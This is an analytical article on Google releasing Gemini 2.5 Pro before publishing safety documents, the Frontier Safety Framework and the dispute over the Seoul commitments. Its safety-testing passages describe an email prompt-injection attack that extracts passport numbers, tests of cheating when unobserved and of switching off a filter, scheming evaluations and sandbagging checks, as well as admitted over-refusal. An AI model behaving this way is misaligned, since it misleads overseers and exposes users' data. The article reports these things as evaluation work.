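# Demis Hassabis, Google, and the late safety documents for Gemini

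## Who is Demis Hassabis, and what are model cards for?

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence researcher, born in London in 1976, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis has a doctorate in neuroscience and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. For years he has been trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of mental work people do, while warning about its risks.

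Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Google belongs to a holding company, Alphabet, and Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both. For some years Alphabet therefore had two leading AI research groups, DeepMind and the Brain team inside Google Research. In April 2023, Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *Google DeepMind* that the two groups would merge into a unit of that name, with Hassabis as its chief executive. Google DeepMind is formally a subsidiary of Alphabet, though Fortune (2025) called it a division of Google, and the difference doesn't matter here. The unit builds the Gemini models, which Google puts into Search, the research tool NotebookLM and many other products. Hassabis ran the unit until August 2026, when *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over and that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and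 chief scientist of Alphabet.

Hassabis was in charge in March 2025, when Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public but did not publish its model card until 22 days later. Sixty UK parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking a promise it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Judging that accusation requires knowing what a model card is and what Google means by a release.

### Three kinds of document

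A group of researchers, nearly all of them at Google, proposed model cards in 2018. Their paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), recommended that developers attach a record of one or two pages to every machine learning model they release. It would cover what the model is for, what it is not for, what data its makers trained and tested it on, and how well it works for different groups of people. The researchers' main worry was bias. Companies had deployed face recognition systems that worked worse for darker-skinned women, and the errors came to light only afterwards. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the section on unsuitable uses. Those labels come with the product, which suggests that the researchers meant the card to come with the model.

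Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, is longer than that, at seven pages, and has a different emphasis. It describes the model's inputs and outputs, its training data (in two general sentences), the hardware, the intended uses and the known limitations, and includes a long table of scores on public benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science. The safety results take up much less room. Google gives five numbers, each a change from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, including 3.6% fewer violations of content policy in English text and a 12.6% improvement at following instructions while staying safe. The main safety limitations Google acknowledges are that the model refuses too often and can sound preachy. Google also lists tests for dangerous capabilities among the work it did before release, but the card contains no results from them.

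Outsiders can check some of this. Google gives the exact model name and settings behind the benchmark scores, so anyone with access to the model can rerun the public tests and compare. The safety scores come from Google's own prompts. For the tests that feed into release decisions, Google keeps the prompts secret even from the team that builds the model, which is reasonable because the team could otherwise train the model on them. But the secrecy also means that outsiders have to take the results on trust.

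A technical report is the longer document that Google publishes for each family of models. In April 2025, Google said it planned to publish these reports after the models reached general availability, so the delay is deliberate. Unlike the April card, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the report for this family, includes results on dangerous capabilities, with definitions and scores, and an account of testing by outside groups.

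A safety percentage also means little on its own. In the April card, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 4.2% fewer policy violations than Gemini 1.5 Pro when responding to images. In the technical report it had 1.8% more, though Google reported no egregious cases. The report covers later versions of the model, and Google expects some variation in these automated scores. Without the prompts and the answers, a reader cannot tell whether the model got worse or the test changed.

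Since then Google DeepMind has also published stand-alone reports under its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for detecting and handling severe risks from its most capable models. According to its frontier safety page, the safety reports give full results and the model cards summarize them. The reports also include more of the reasoning. For the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), staff studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, asked specialists what each phase of an attack had cost, and estimated how much of that phase AI could take over. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) adds sections on monitoring after launch and on whether the model notices tests and underperforms on purpose.

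With a report like this, an outsider can at least dispute whether these were the right attacks to study or whether the tests resemble them, but still can't check the specialists' estimates or repeat the private tests.

### What a critical capability level is

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) sets thresholds called critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody adds safeguards. To set one, the staff work out how a model could lead to severe harm and identify the minimum capabilities it would need.

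When Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model reached Cyber Uplift Level 1, for example, if it could help significantly with high-impact cyberattacks and so cut their overall cost to a tenth or less. Nobody can measure that directly without running attacks, so Google used 48 hacking exercises instead. In each, the model had to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The exercises covered finding out about a target, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. An exercise counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 to 50 attempts. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the model solved 7 of 8 easy exercises, 14 of 28 medium ones and 6 of 12 hard ones, where hard means the level of an experienced professional.

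Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical capability level but had passed the alert threshold, which Google sets lower so that it has warning before a later model reaches the critical level. When a model passes the alert threshold, the framework calls for a response plan. In this case, that meant testing cyber skills more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

Reaching the critical capability level itself would not automatically have stopped a release. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind can still release a model at that level if an internal governance body decides that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. The body may consider, among other things, whether competitors already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards.

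The definition and the scores are public, but whether the scores meet the definition is mostly Google's judgment. A score of six out of twelve was enough to trigger the alert but not to reach the level, and it is hard to tell from outside why the lines fall there. The definition has also become vaguer. It used to refer to a tenfold fall in cost, and now refers to enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard exercises but none of a new, harder set of 13 from start to finish, and Google DeepMind again found the alert threshold met and the level not reached. That finding may well be right, but the outside commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* fairly criticizes the policy for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

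### What counts as a release

Google brings out its models in stages, and the names of the stages are important in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table combines three sets of definitions. It defines the experimental stage as Google described it to developers in March 2025. The definition of the preview stage draws on a 2026 version of the same guidance and on the launch stages of Google Cloud, the company's business computing arm. The definition of general availability follows Google Cloud.

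| Stage | Who can use the model | Intended use | What Google commits to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | All users of Google's developer service | Trying it out and giving feedback, not running a finished product | Very little: Google can swap the model without notice and may never finish it |
| Preview | Customers, often after a public announcement and usually for a fee | Testing, and in some cases finished products | At least two weeks' notice before Google phases a model out; no technical support commitments on Google Cloud |
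| General availability | All customers | Finished products | A service agreement, where one applies, and normal support |

The boundaries are less clear than they look in the table. In March 2025, Google's menus labeled experimental models "Preview", and the two later sets of guidance differ on whether customers should build finished products on a preview.

Business customers can use these stages to judge how far to rely on the model. But members of the public can use it in roughly the same way at every stage, by opening a web page or writing a few lines of code and asking it questions. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack doesn't need a service agreement. With the May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, users of AI Studio, Google's website for trying out models, could even turn some safety filters down or off.

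Not every model passes through all the release stages. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the documents, notes that Gemini 2.0 Pro was released only as an experimental model. If a company had to publish a safety document only at general availability, it would never have had to publish one for that model. Version 3.1 of Google's framework sets an earlier deadline for the company's own tests. It calls for an assessment of critical capabilities before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, with a possible exception for low-risk deployments such as access for a small number of trusted testers.

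### Testing before release and after it

The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a British government body that tests advanced AI models. Unlike ordinary outsiders, it can sometimes examine a model before its public release, but only with the developer's cooperation. In the spring of 2025, no British law required a company to hand over an unreleased model.

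If testers find a problem before release, the developer can still change the model, delay it or decide not to release it. After release, far more people look for problems, since anyone with an account can, and the developer can still patch the model or withdraw it. But by then people have had access to the flawed version, possibly for weeks.

When a model is released in stages, the same test can come before one release and after another. Outside groups tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for several weeks, but the technical report says they focused on the preview version of 6 May and did not test the final one. That date was before general availability in June, but six weeks after the public could first use an experimental version. The report also mentions "a government body", which it does not name, among the outside testers Google brings in for models with new capabilities.

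A company can test a model on time and still publish the safety documents late. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April 2025 that the company had run its internal evaluations before releasing the model and that the documents were coming. If so, the public could not see the safety work, which is a smaller failing than releasing an untested model. Outsiders had no way at the time to tell which had happened.

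### Counting the days

Documentation lag is the number of days between the first public access to a model and the publication of its safety document. Gemini 2.5 Pro first became publicly available on 25 March 2025, a date included in the name of its first version, "exp-03-25". Its model card is dated 16 April, which makes the lag 22 days.

The length of the lag depends on which dates are used. Counting from general availability in June gives no lag, because the card was already two months old. Counting until results on critical capability levels appeared gives a lag longer than 22 days, because the April card had none. Google's index of model cards mostly shows when Google last updated each card, which for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 27 June 2025. Mistaking that for the date of first publication would give a lag of 94 days.

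First public access is the better starting point for a question about safety, because that is when strangers can begin to misuse a model or be harmed by it. Whether Google promised to use that starting point depends on the wording of its promise.

Twenty-two days is a short gap, but it is interesting even if Gemini 2.5 Pro was not dangerous. Demis Hassabis, who heads the unit that built the model, had spent years telling people to take the risks of AI seriously, and publishing a seven-page document on time is one of the easiest safety promises to keep. Product deadlines may decide such matters whatever Hassabis thinks, but that explanation needs testing against the evidence. How far can the leader of a subsidiary, even one who worries about the risks, make the parent company keep its safety promises?

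## What happened when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 in a blog post, *Gemini 2.5*, by Koray Kavukcuoglu, then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer. Kavukcuoglu called it the company's most intelligent model and wrote that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The model ranked first on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which answers people prefer. It also scored 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from specialists, the best result for a model without tools. The post contains nothing about safety testing.

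Subscribers to Gemini Advanced, the paid version of Google's chatbot app, could use the new model that day, and everyone else could try it in AI Studio. Access there was apparently free, since Kavukcuoglu wrote that pricing for heavier use would come in the following weeks. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background document from the campaign group behind the later letter, also dates free access to 25 March. On 29 March, Google made the model available to all Gemini app users. Android Authority (2025) reproduced the announcement, in which the app's team said it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". According to TIME, the app had hundreds of millions of free users.

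Criticism began within days. Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory", because without a model card nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had run any safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their own models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons. Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposedly better than those models, and outsiders couldn't know whether it carried the same risk.

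Google DeepMind did not answer the newsletter's request for comment before publication, but a spokesperson sent Fortune a statement on 2 April. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quoted it a week later. The spokesperson said that testing before release had included "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". Google runs development evaluations while it trains a model, and staff outside the team that builds the model run assurance evaluations. The quoted words don't mention tests for dangerous capabilities or outside testers, but the spokesperson used the word "including", so the testing may have included both.

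### "Experimental"

On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the card was missing because Google considered the model an "experimental" release. According to TIME's later summary of the interview, she said Google releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them before the production launch. It would publish a card only at that launch, with the results of safety tests that Doshi said Google had already run on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

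Google had given the model to every user of its app five days earlier, so it is hard to call the release limited. The card that eventually appeared also fits the explanation badly. Google titled it "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", which suggested a newer model, but its benchmark scores came from the experimental version released in March. Google confirmed in a footnote to the May edition of the card that both names referred to the same model. So Google did not need to collect feedback and improve the model before writing the card. Some of the scores had been in the launch post three weeks earlier, including 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam and 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Google therefore had much of the material for the longest part of the card on launch day.

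In fairness, Google published the card two months before the model reached general availability, which is earlier than Doshi's account required.

When Nolan and Kahn published their article on 9 April, Google had still not published a model card. They had also asked whether the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, had examined the model. The spokesperson's statement did not address the question. Google had given the British institute earlier generations of Gemini to test.

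### The card of 16 April

The card came out on 16 April. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, said it was six pages long, and TIME said eight. The file has seven numbered pages, and the safety section starts on the fifth.

Google lists these kinds of safety work there:

- automated and human tests during and after training
- red teaming by human specialists, who try to provoke the model into bad behavior
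- automated red teaming, in which software does the same at scale
- assurance evaluations
- evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework
- reviews by the Responsibility and Safety Council, a Google DeepMind governance body that, according to the card, "made release decisions"

Google gives numbers only for the automated tests during training. These are the five comparisons with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google notes do not cover human evaluation or red teaming. For the assurance evaluations, Google says only in general terms that the model rarely broke content policies and did better than Gemini 1.5. The card has no results for either kind of red teaming or for the Frontier Safety Framework.

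The model card shows that Google had looked for dangerous capabilities but not what it had found. It does not name the areas of risk tested or state whether the model had reached a critical capability level or an alert threshold. It gives no dates for safety tests and does not mention outside testers. Google lists its safeguards in a few words each ("dataset filtering", for example) without evidence of how well they work. Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities, "coming soon".

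Kevin Bankston, a senior adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" in a long thread on X, Kahn and Nolan reported. He said the missing results suggested that Google had not finished its safety testing before the release and perhaps still hadn't. He said it was also possible that Google had finished but now withheld results until a model reached all users. Another concern was Google's plan to publish a fuller report only once for each model family, because companies adapt models for special uses such as coding or cybersecurity, and an adapted model can behave very differently from the original.

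*Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) summarized related complaints from two other specialists. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, objected that Google had published so little information, so late, that nobody could verify whether it was keeping its public safety commitments. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, pointed out that Google had last published results on dangerous capabilities in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. By his count, Google had gone ten months without publishing any such results, and had released the whole Gemini 2.0 generation in that time.

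According to Gülen, the critics also said that the card didn't mention the Frontier Safety Framework. The card does include it in Google's list of tests, but naming a policy is not evidence that the company followed it.

A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion the company had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a more detailed technical report would come with the final version of the model.

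### What Google added in the spring

On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included results on dangerous capabilities. It revised the card again on 9 May to cover a new preview of the model. The May edition has separate results for the March version that the public had been using.

The most important of these concerned cyberattacks. The March version solved 4 of 12 hard hacking exercises and 11 of 28 medium ones, fewer than the final version solved in June but enough to pass the alert threshold. Google wrote that a later revision might reach the critical capability level itself within months. The 16 April card included none of this, although a safety document is supposed to give this kind of warning. The results did not mean that the March model was dangerous, and Google concluded that it had reached no critical capability level in any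 area.

Google's experts asked the model open-ended questions about weapons, covering steps an attacker would have to complete. Its answers were more detailed and accurate than those of earlier models, and a few were "potentially actionable", but it could not help consistently at all the key steps. Google did not ask the model such questions about chemical weapons. The company wrote that "third party external testers" covered chemistry, but did not name them or report what they found.

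Google also tested whether the model could deceive people. In one exercise, the model worked as a customer support agent and could close more tickets by cheating if an overseer didn't catch it. Other exercises tested whether the model understood its own situation well enough to change it, for example by switching off a filter that stopped it from swearing in an angry email. The model solved 2 of the 5 deception exercises and 2 of the 11 exercises about its own situation. Google judged these abilities too weak to threaten human control.

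The April card suggests that Google ran these tests before it released the model. It lists evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework among work done "prior to release". In the May edition, Google dropped those words and moved the framework out of the list. It now based its confidence on tests of the older Gemini 2.0, which had indicated that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical capability level. This is how the alert thresholds are supposed to work. If one model stays below them, Google assumes that models developed before the next round of tests will not reach the critical level. Under that logic, Google could release Gemini 2.5 Pro first and finish testing it afterwards.

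The change of wording may be ordinary editing, since the May edition covered two versions of the model. Google gives no dates for the tests in either edition. It very probably ran its routine safety tests before 25 March, as Doshi and the spokesperson both said. The evidence is weaker for the dangerous-capability tests, and Bankston may be right to suspect that some were unfinished. Their results came out 12 days after the first card, which is consistent with either account.

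The May edition also shows that the five safety scores in the April card were not very reliable. Google rescored the same March model with revised tests, and several results changed a lot. The table compares these results with the June technical report's scores for the later version. All scores are changes from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Lower numbers are better for violations, and higher numbers are better in the last two rows.

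| Measure | March version, April card | March version, May card | Later version, June report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, English text | −3.6% | −7.0% | −0.9% |
| Policy violations, other languages | −2.1% | −2.1% | −3.5% |
| Policy violations, responses to images | −4.2% | −0.8% | +1.8% |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7% | +5.7% | +18.4% |
| Following instructions while staying safe | +12.6% | +4.3% | +14.8% |

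The first two columns of numbers describe the same model, so the differences between them must come from the tests. In the new scores, most of the improvement on images disappeared, while the improvement on English text nearly doubled. Google warned that these scores were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards, and there is no sign that it changed the tests to make the model look better. But a buyer or regulator who relied on the April figures would have had a poor idea of how much safer the model was.

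### The technical report

Google had meanwhile released the new preview on 6 May. Kilpatrick (2025) wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that it came "a couple of weeks early" so that developers could start using it before the company's annual conference. Google was able to hold back a release for testing, though, and did so later that month with Deep Think, a mode in which the model considers several hypotheses before it answers. Google wrote in *Gemini 2.5* that it was taking extra time to conduct frontier safety evaluations and get advice from safety experts.

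The technical report, also called *Gemini 2.5*, is dated 17 June, 84 days after the public first got access to the model. It updates the results on dangerous capabilities and supplies much of what critics had said was missing in April. For example, Google had other Gemini models attack the new one in automated red teaming. They found violations of Google's policy on dangerous content 24.3% of the time, compared with 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

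Google also reported how well the model resisted hidden instructions. In this kind of attack, someone sends the user an email containing instructions for the AI to send private information to the attacker. The model reads them when the user asks it to summarize the inbox. Google tried three ways of writing such emails in 500 simulated conversations that contained made-up passport numbers. The best emails of each type extracted the number in 31%, 61% and 64% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted these attacks better than Gemini 1.5 Pro had, but anyone thinking of connecting it to their email in March would have wanted to know these results.

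The report also contains the first findings from outside testers. Google paid several groups, let them design their own tests and gave them access to the model through AI Studio. One group tested for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its users do not want. It found that the model was about as capable of scheming as other models, and not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Another group had specialists in biology, chemistry and logistics play attackers and draw up a plan with the model's help, then graded whether the plan would work. The model often gave accurate information, but the steps were too general to be useful. Testers who worked on cyberattacks found a marked improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro.

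These are Google's summaries of the groups' work. Google staff also rated how serious the outputs were, and the report does not name any of the groups. It is also unclear when the groups did their testing. They mainly tested the May preview, which developers could use from its first day, so much of the testing probably took place while the public was already using the model. But Google had mentioned outside testers by 28 April, so some of them may have started on an earlier version.

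### The letter to Hassabis

On 29 August 2025, PauseAI UK, the British branch of the campaign group, published an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) addresses Hassabis as the company's chief executive, refers to the day "when you released Gemini 2.5 Pro", and cites his statement that AGI might arrive within five years.

PauseAI's volunteers had collected signatures by writing to their members of parliament. Sixty parliamentarians had signed by the day of publication, and the list has since grown to 63. They come from more than ten parties and include Des Browne, a former defence secretary, Beeban Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights, and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford. The letter showed concern across parties but was not a threat of legislation. Only 14 of the 63 signatories sit in the House of Commons, while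 22 are members of the House of Lords, including two bishops, and 27 belong to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which do not regulate AI companies.

The signatories asked Google DeepMind to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, whatever the company calls the release. They also asked for a timetable for publishing safety reports on all future models. For each release, they wanted the company to state which government bodies and outside groups had tested the model and exactly when.

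The letter is unfair to Google in a few places. It says the card appeared "a month later", when the gap was 22 days, and it leaves out the longer card of 28 April and the June report with its pages on outside testing. PauseAI acknowledged the later reports in its background document, but objected that none of them named the outside testers or stated whether governments had taken part. The June report's account of outside testing mentions civil society groups and commercial organizations, but not the British institute.

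Other companies had also released models without safety reports. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group picked Google because Google DeepMind's headquarters are nearby, in London.

### When the UK institute got the model

PauseAI UK had shared the letter with TIME before publishing it, and the magazine again asked Google DeepMind the unanswered question about government testing. A spokesperson said that the company had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to the UK AI Security Institute and other outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google said that the institute had received the model only after the release on 25 March. With this answer, Google met part of the signatories' third request, almost five months after Fortune had asked about the testing.

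TIME does not report when the institute or the three named groups got access to the model. The institute may have had it within days of the release or only weeks later. Any findings from the institute came too late to affect the decision to open the model to the public in March, but Google could still have used them for the May and June versions.

Google's spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models go through "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the spokesperson also defended the company's testing and reporting as transparent. Neither article includes a comment from Hassabis or the British government on the letter. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary,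 had said in the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025, according to TIME, the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI.

Much of Google's defence holds up. Google tested the model before release, at least in the routine ways, and the British institute and other outsiders examined it. Within five weeks Google published results on dangerous capabilities, which showed that the model had reached no critical level. The claim about the institute is accurate too, though many readers would have thought it meant a check before launch. The spokesperson described these checks as part of Google's "development process". A test in April or May belongs to that process if an experimental model is still in development. But if the model was deployed on 25 March, as the signatories argued, the institute received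 it too late to test it before deployment.

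## Did the release break the Seoul commitments?

Between July 2023 and May 2024, governments and AI companies announced four sets of voluntary safety commitments that cover Google. No court or regulator can enforce them. The parliamentarians' letter relies on the last set, from the Seoul summit, but the earlier ones are also relevant, and the oldest is the strictest in one respect.

### What the companies promised

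Google was among the companies that signed up at the White House in July 2023, as Fortune reported. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". In the sixth, the companies commit to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include:

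- the safety evaluations the company conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities where it is responsible to disclose them
- serious limits on what the model can do
- its effects on fairness and bias
- the results of adversarial testing of whether the model was fit to deploy

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so under that wording the commitments did not lapse when President Biden left office in January 2025.

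The G7 governments followed in October 2023 with the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Under the code, developers should publish transparency reports with "meaningful information" for all new significant releases, and test their systems before deployment using both their own staff and independent outsiders. But the governments only "call on" companies to do these things, so the code is closer to a request than a promise. Nolan nonetheless included it among the pledges that critics thought Google had broken, and Google has accepted it at least enough to file a public report on how it follows the code.

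Google and Google DeepMind took part, under separate names, in the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where the subject was testing by governments. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, the participants acknowledged that developers and governments should test new models before and after deployment. They expressed a "shared ambition" to put these ideas into practice, starting with the next generation of models, but no company promised to hand over a particular model by a particular date.

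The UK government's summary of the summit described the outcome more strongly, as an agreement to "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* also reported that four major developers had agreed to give the British institute access before deployment, and that three of them had not done so by late April 2024, according to Politico.

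The Seoul commitments came on 21 May 2024. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, and to follow eight numbered commitments. The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro turns on four passages:

- **General pledge.** The companies affirm that they will implement current best practices, which include to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use".
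- **Commitment I.** They will assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' life, "including before deploying that model or system". They should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent testers or their home governments.
- **Commitment VII.** They will be publicly transparent about how they carry out commitments I to VI, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".
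- **Commitment VIII.** They will explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments", take part in assessing the risks of their models.

News reports conflated these passages. Nolan and TIME both wrote that the companies had pledged to "publicly report" their risk assessments, but those words come from the general pledge, which is about capabilities, limits and uses. Risk assessments come under commitment VII, which has an exemption.

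### Who signed

The signatory in the Seoul text is Google, not its subsidiary Google DeepMind. But the UK government's press release for the event, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists "Google / Google DeepMind". In it, Tom Lue, then general counsel and head of governance at Google DeepMind, welcomes the agreement on the company's behalf. Before Bletchley, the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* had also listed Google DeepMind, rather than Google, among its six companies. Google DeepMind seems to have handled much of this diplomacy.

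PauseAI UK wrote to Hassabis about "Google DeepMind's failure", but the Seoul commitments cover all of Google, including the teams that run AI Studio and the Gemini app. If Google DeepMind had wanted to wait for a model card and a product team had refused, Google would still have been responsible.

Which company signed also affects which government Google should have gone to. The Seoul text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. So the British institute had no special claim to Gemini 2.5 Pro under the Seoul commitments, though it could count as an independent tester or as a body the American government considered appropriate. If Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, had been the signatory, the British government would have had that claim as its home government.

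### The accusation, step by step

The claim that Google broke its word by releasing the model without a report needs five premises:

1. Google made the promise.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the kind of model the promise covered.
3. Google deployed it on 25 March 2025.
4. The promise required a public report by that date.
5. No such report existed.

Nobody seriously disputes that Google made the promise, and the last premise is nearly right as well. Google published no safety report of any kind until the model card of 16 April. On launch day, though, it published benchmark scores, which are a report of capabilities, and it already had a general policy on prohibited uses for its AI products. So it had delivered part of what the general Seoul pledge covers, but it had published no account of the model's limits or its safety tests.

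Gemini 2.5 Pro also appears to fall within the scope of the Seoul commitments, which cover general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Google had advertised the model as ahead of its rivals.

The White House wording is a little harder to apply, because it covers only models that are more powerful overall than the industry frontier. If that means the frontier of July 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were the leading models, Gemini 2.5 Pro easily exceeded it. If the frontier moves as new models come out, Google could have argued that its model was ahead on some tests and behind on others, though that would have been awkward a week after the launch post. Fortune thought the model was almost certainly covered, and the newsletter Transformer thought it clearly was.

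That leaves the questions of deployment and timing.

### Does an experimental release count?

The companies did not define "deployment" in the Seoul commitments, so Google's explanation that this was an "experimental" release is worth considering. Such an explanation can be sensible for a small trial. A developer can learn about an unfinished model's risks by showing it to a few hundred testers, and requiring a full safety report before every small trial would discourage developers from running them.

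However, Google's own use of the word "deployment" counts against it. Google (2025) filed its report under the Hiroshima code on 22 April, four weeks after the release. In it, the company called a gradual approach to deployment "a critical risk mitigation" and listed the steps: tests inside the company, then trusted testers outside it, then "a small portion of our user base". If access for a small portion of users is a step in deployment, the free access that Google gave everyone in March must be too.

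Speaking to TIME, Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that releases a vehicle and asks for feedback when the brakes don't work. The comparison is harsh on a company that had run at least some safety tests, but Croft is right to treat this as a release, because a model that anyone can use is no longer in development, whatever its label.

The label is even less help to Google under the White House pledge, which applies to "public releases" and does not mention deployment as a condition. Google itself called this a release, and it was plainly public. The pledge is limited to "significant" releases, so Google's only remaining defense would be that this one was not significant, but it had called the model its most intelligent.

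### Was a report due on 25 March?

The weakest premise is that the Seoul commitments required a report by the day of release. Neither the general pledge nor commitment VII sets a deadline for publishing anything about a particular model. The omission is unlikely to be an oversight, because the same text does set other deadlines, requiring companies to publish their frameworks by the French summit and to assess risks before deployment. The White House pledge also sets no deadline for publishing a report on a particular model.

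One could reply that a promise without a deadline commits Google to very little. It could publish its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2035 and still claim to have kept its word. And if a model card is due only at the production launch, it might never be due at all, since Gemini 2.0 Pro never got past the experimental stage.

People normally take a promise with no date to mean within a reasonable time, and what counts as reasonable depends on what the promised thing is for. The White House text helps to identify that purpose, because in it the companies acknowledge that people should understand the known capabilities and limits of the systems "they use or interact with". A person who used Gemini 2.5 Pro on 30 March had no safety report to consult.

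Another argument that Google broke the commitments rests on the general Seoul pledge to implement *current best practices*. Transformer pointed out in March 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta had published cards alongside their new models. If that was the best practice of the time, then Google had committed to publishing at launch. But the practice was inconsistent, and Transformer also noted that OpenAI had recently released its Deep Research tool without a card. Best practice is also, by definition, better than what most companies do, so it is a hard standard to use when accusing one of them.

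Under the Seoul text, companies may also change how they meet the commitments, but they should announce the changes and their reasons in public updates. In its annual responsible AI update in February, Google (2025) wrote that it "regularly" published model cards and technical reports. Nine days after the release, its head of product explained the exception for experimental models to a news site. Perhaps that interview counts as a public update because it gave a reason publicly, but it looks more like an answer to criticism.

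This establishes that Google owed the public a report at around the time the public got the model, though not that the deadline was 25 March. It is hard to call the report's timing "around the time" when everyone had already had free access for three to five weeks.

### Did Google assess the risks first?

Unlike the others, Commitment I has a deadline, since companies must assess a model's risks before they deploy it. In the letter, PauseAI UK describes this as a promise to conduct "safety tests" before deploying, which is stricter than the original wording. Companies only have to "assess" the risks, which they can do partly by reasoning from an older model. Google seems to have done this for dangerous capabilities, based on its tests of Gemini 2.0.

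Whether that is enough depends on how strictly one reads the words "that model or system". An inference from the previous model is an assessment of sorts, and in this case it was correct. But it would have failed in the case that matters most, where a new model is unexpectedly more capable than the last. Google could settle the factual part of the argument by publishing the dates of its dangerous-capability tests. Without them, nobody outside the company can show or rule out a breach.

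Google cannot have considered the British institute's outside evaluation of this model when it decided to release it, because the institute received the model only after 25 March. But the commitments require companies to consider outside results only "as appropriate" and let them judge what is appropriate, which makes this promise almost impossible to break. PauseAI recognizes this in its background document, where it accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of commitment I.

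The accusation is fair if the commitments are judged by their spirit. If outside testing before release was not appropriate for a model that Google considered the best in the world, it is hard to think of one for which it would be. The Bletchley statement, which repeats the phrase "before and after", supports this view. Google could answer that the statement was about the models of 2024 and that nobody had promised anything specific. Both points are correct, and they show how little the governments had secured.

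### The exemption for commercial secrets

Commitment VII is the broadest of the Seoul promises on openness and has the widest exception. Computer Weekly reported on the day of the summit that the commitment let companies withhold sensitive commercial information from the public, though they should still share it with trusted bodies such as governments.

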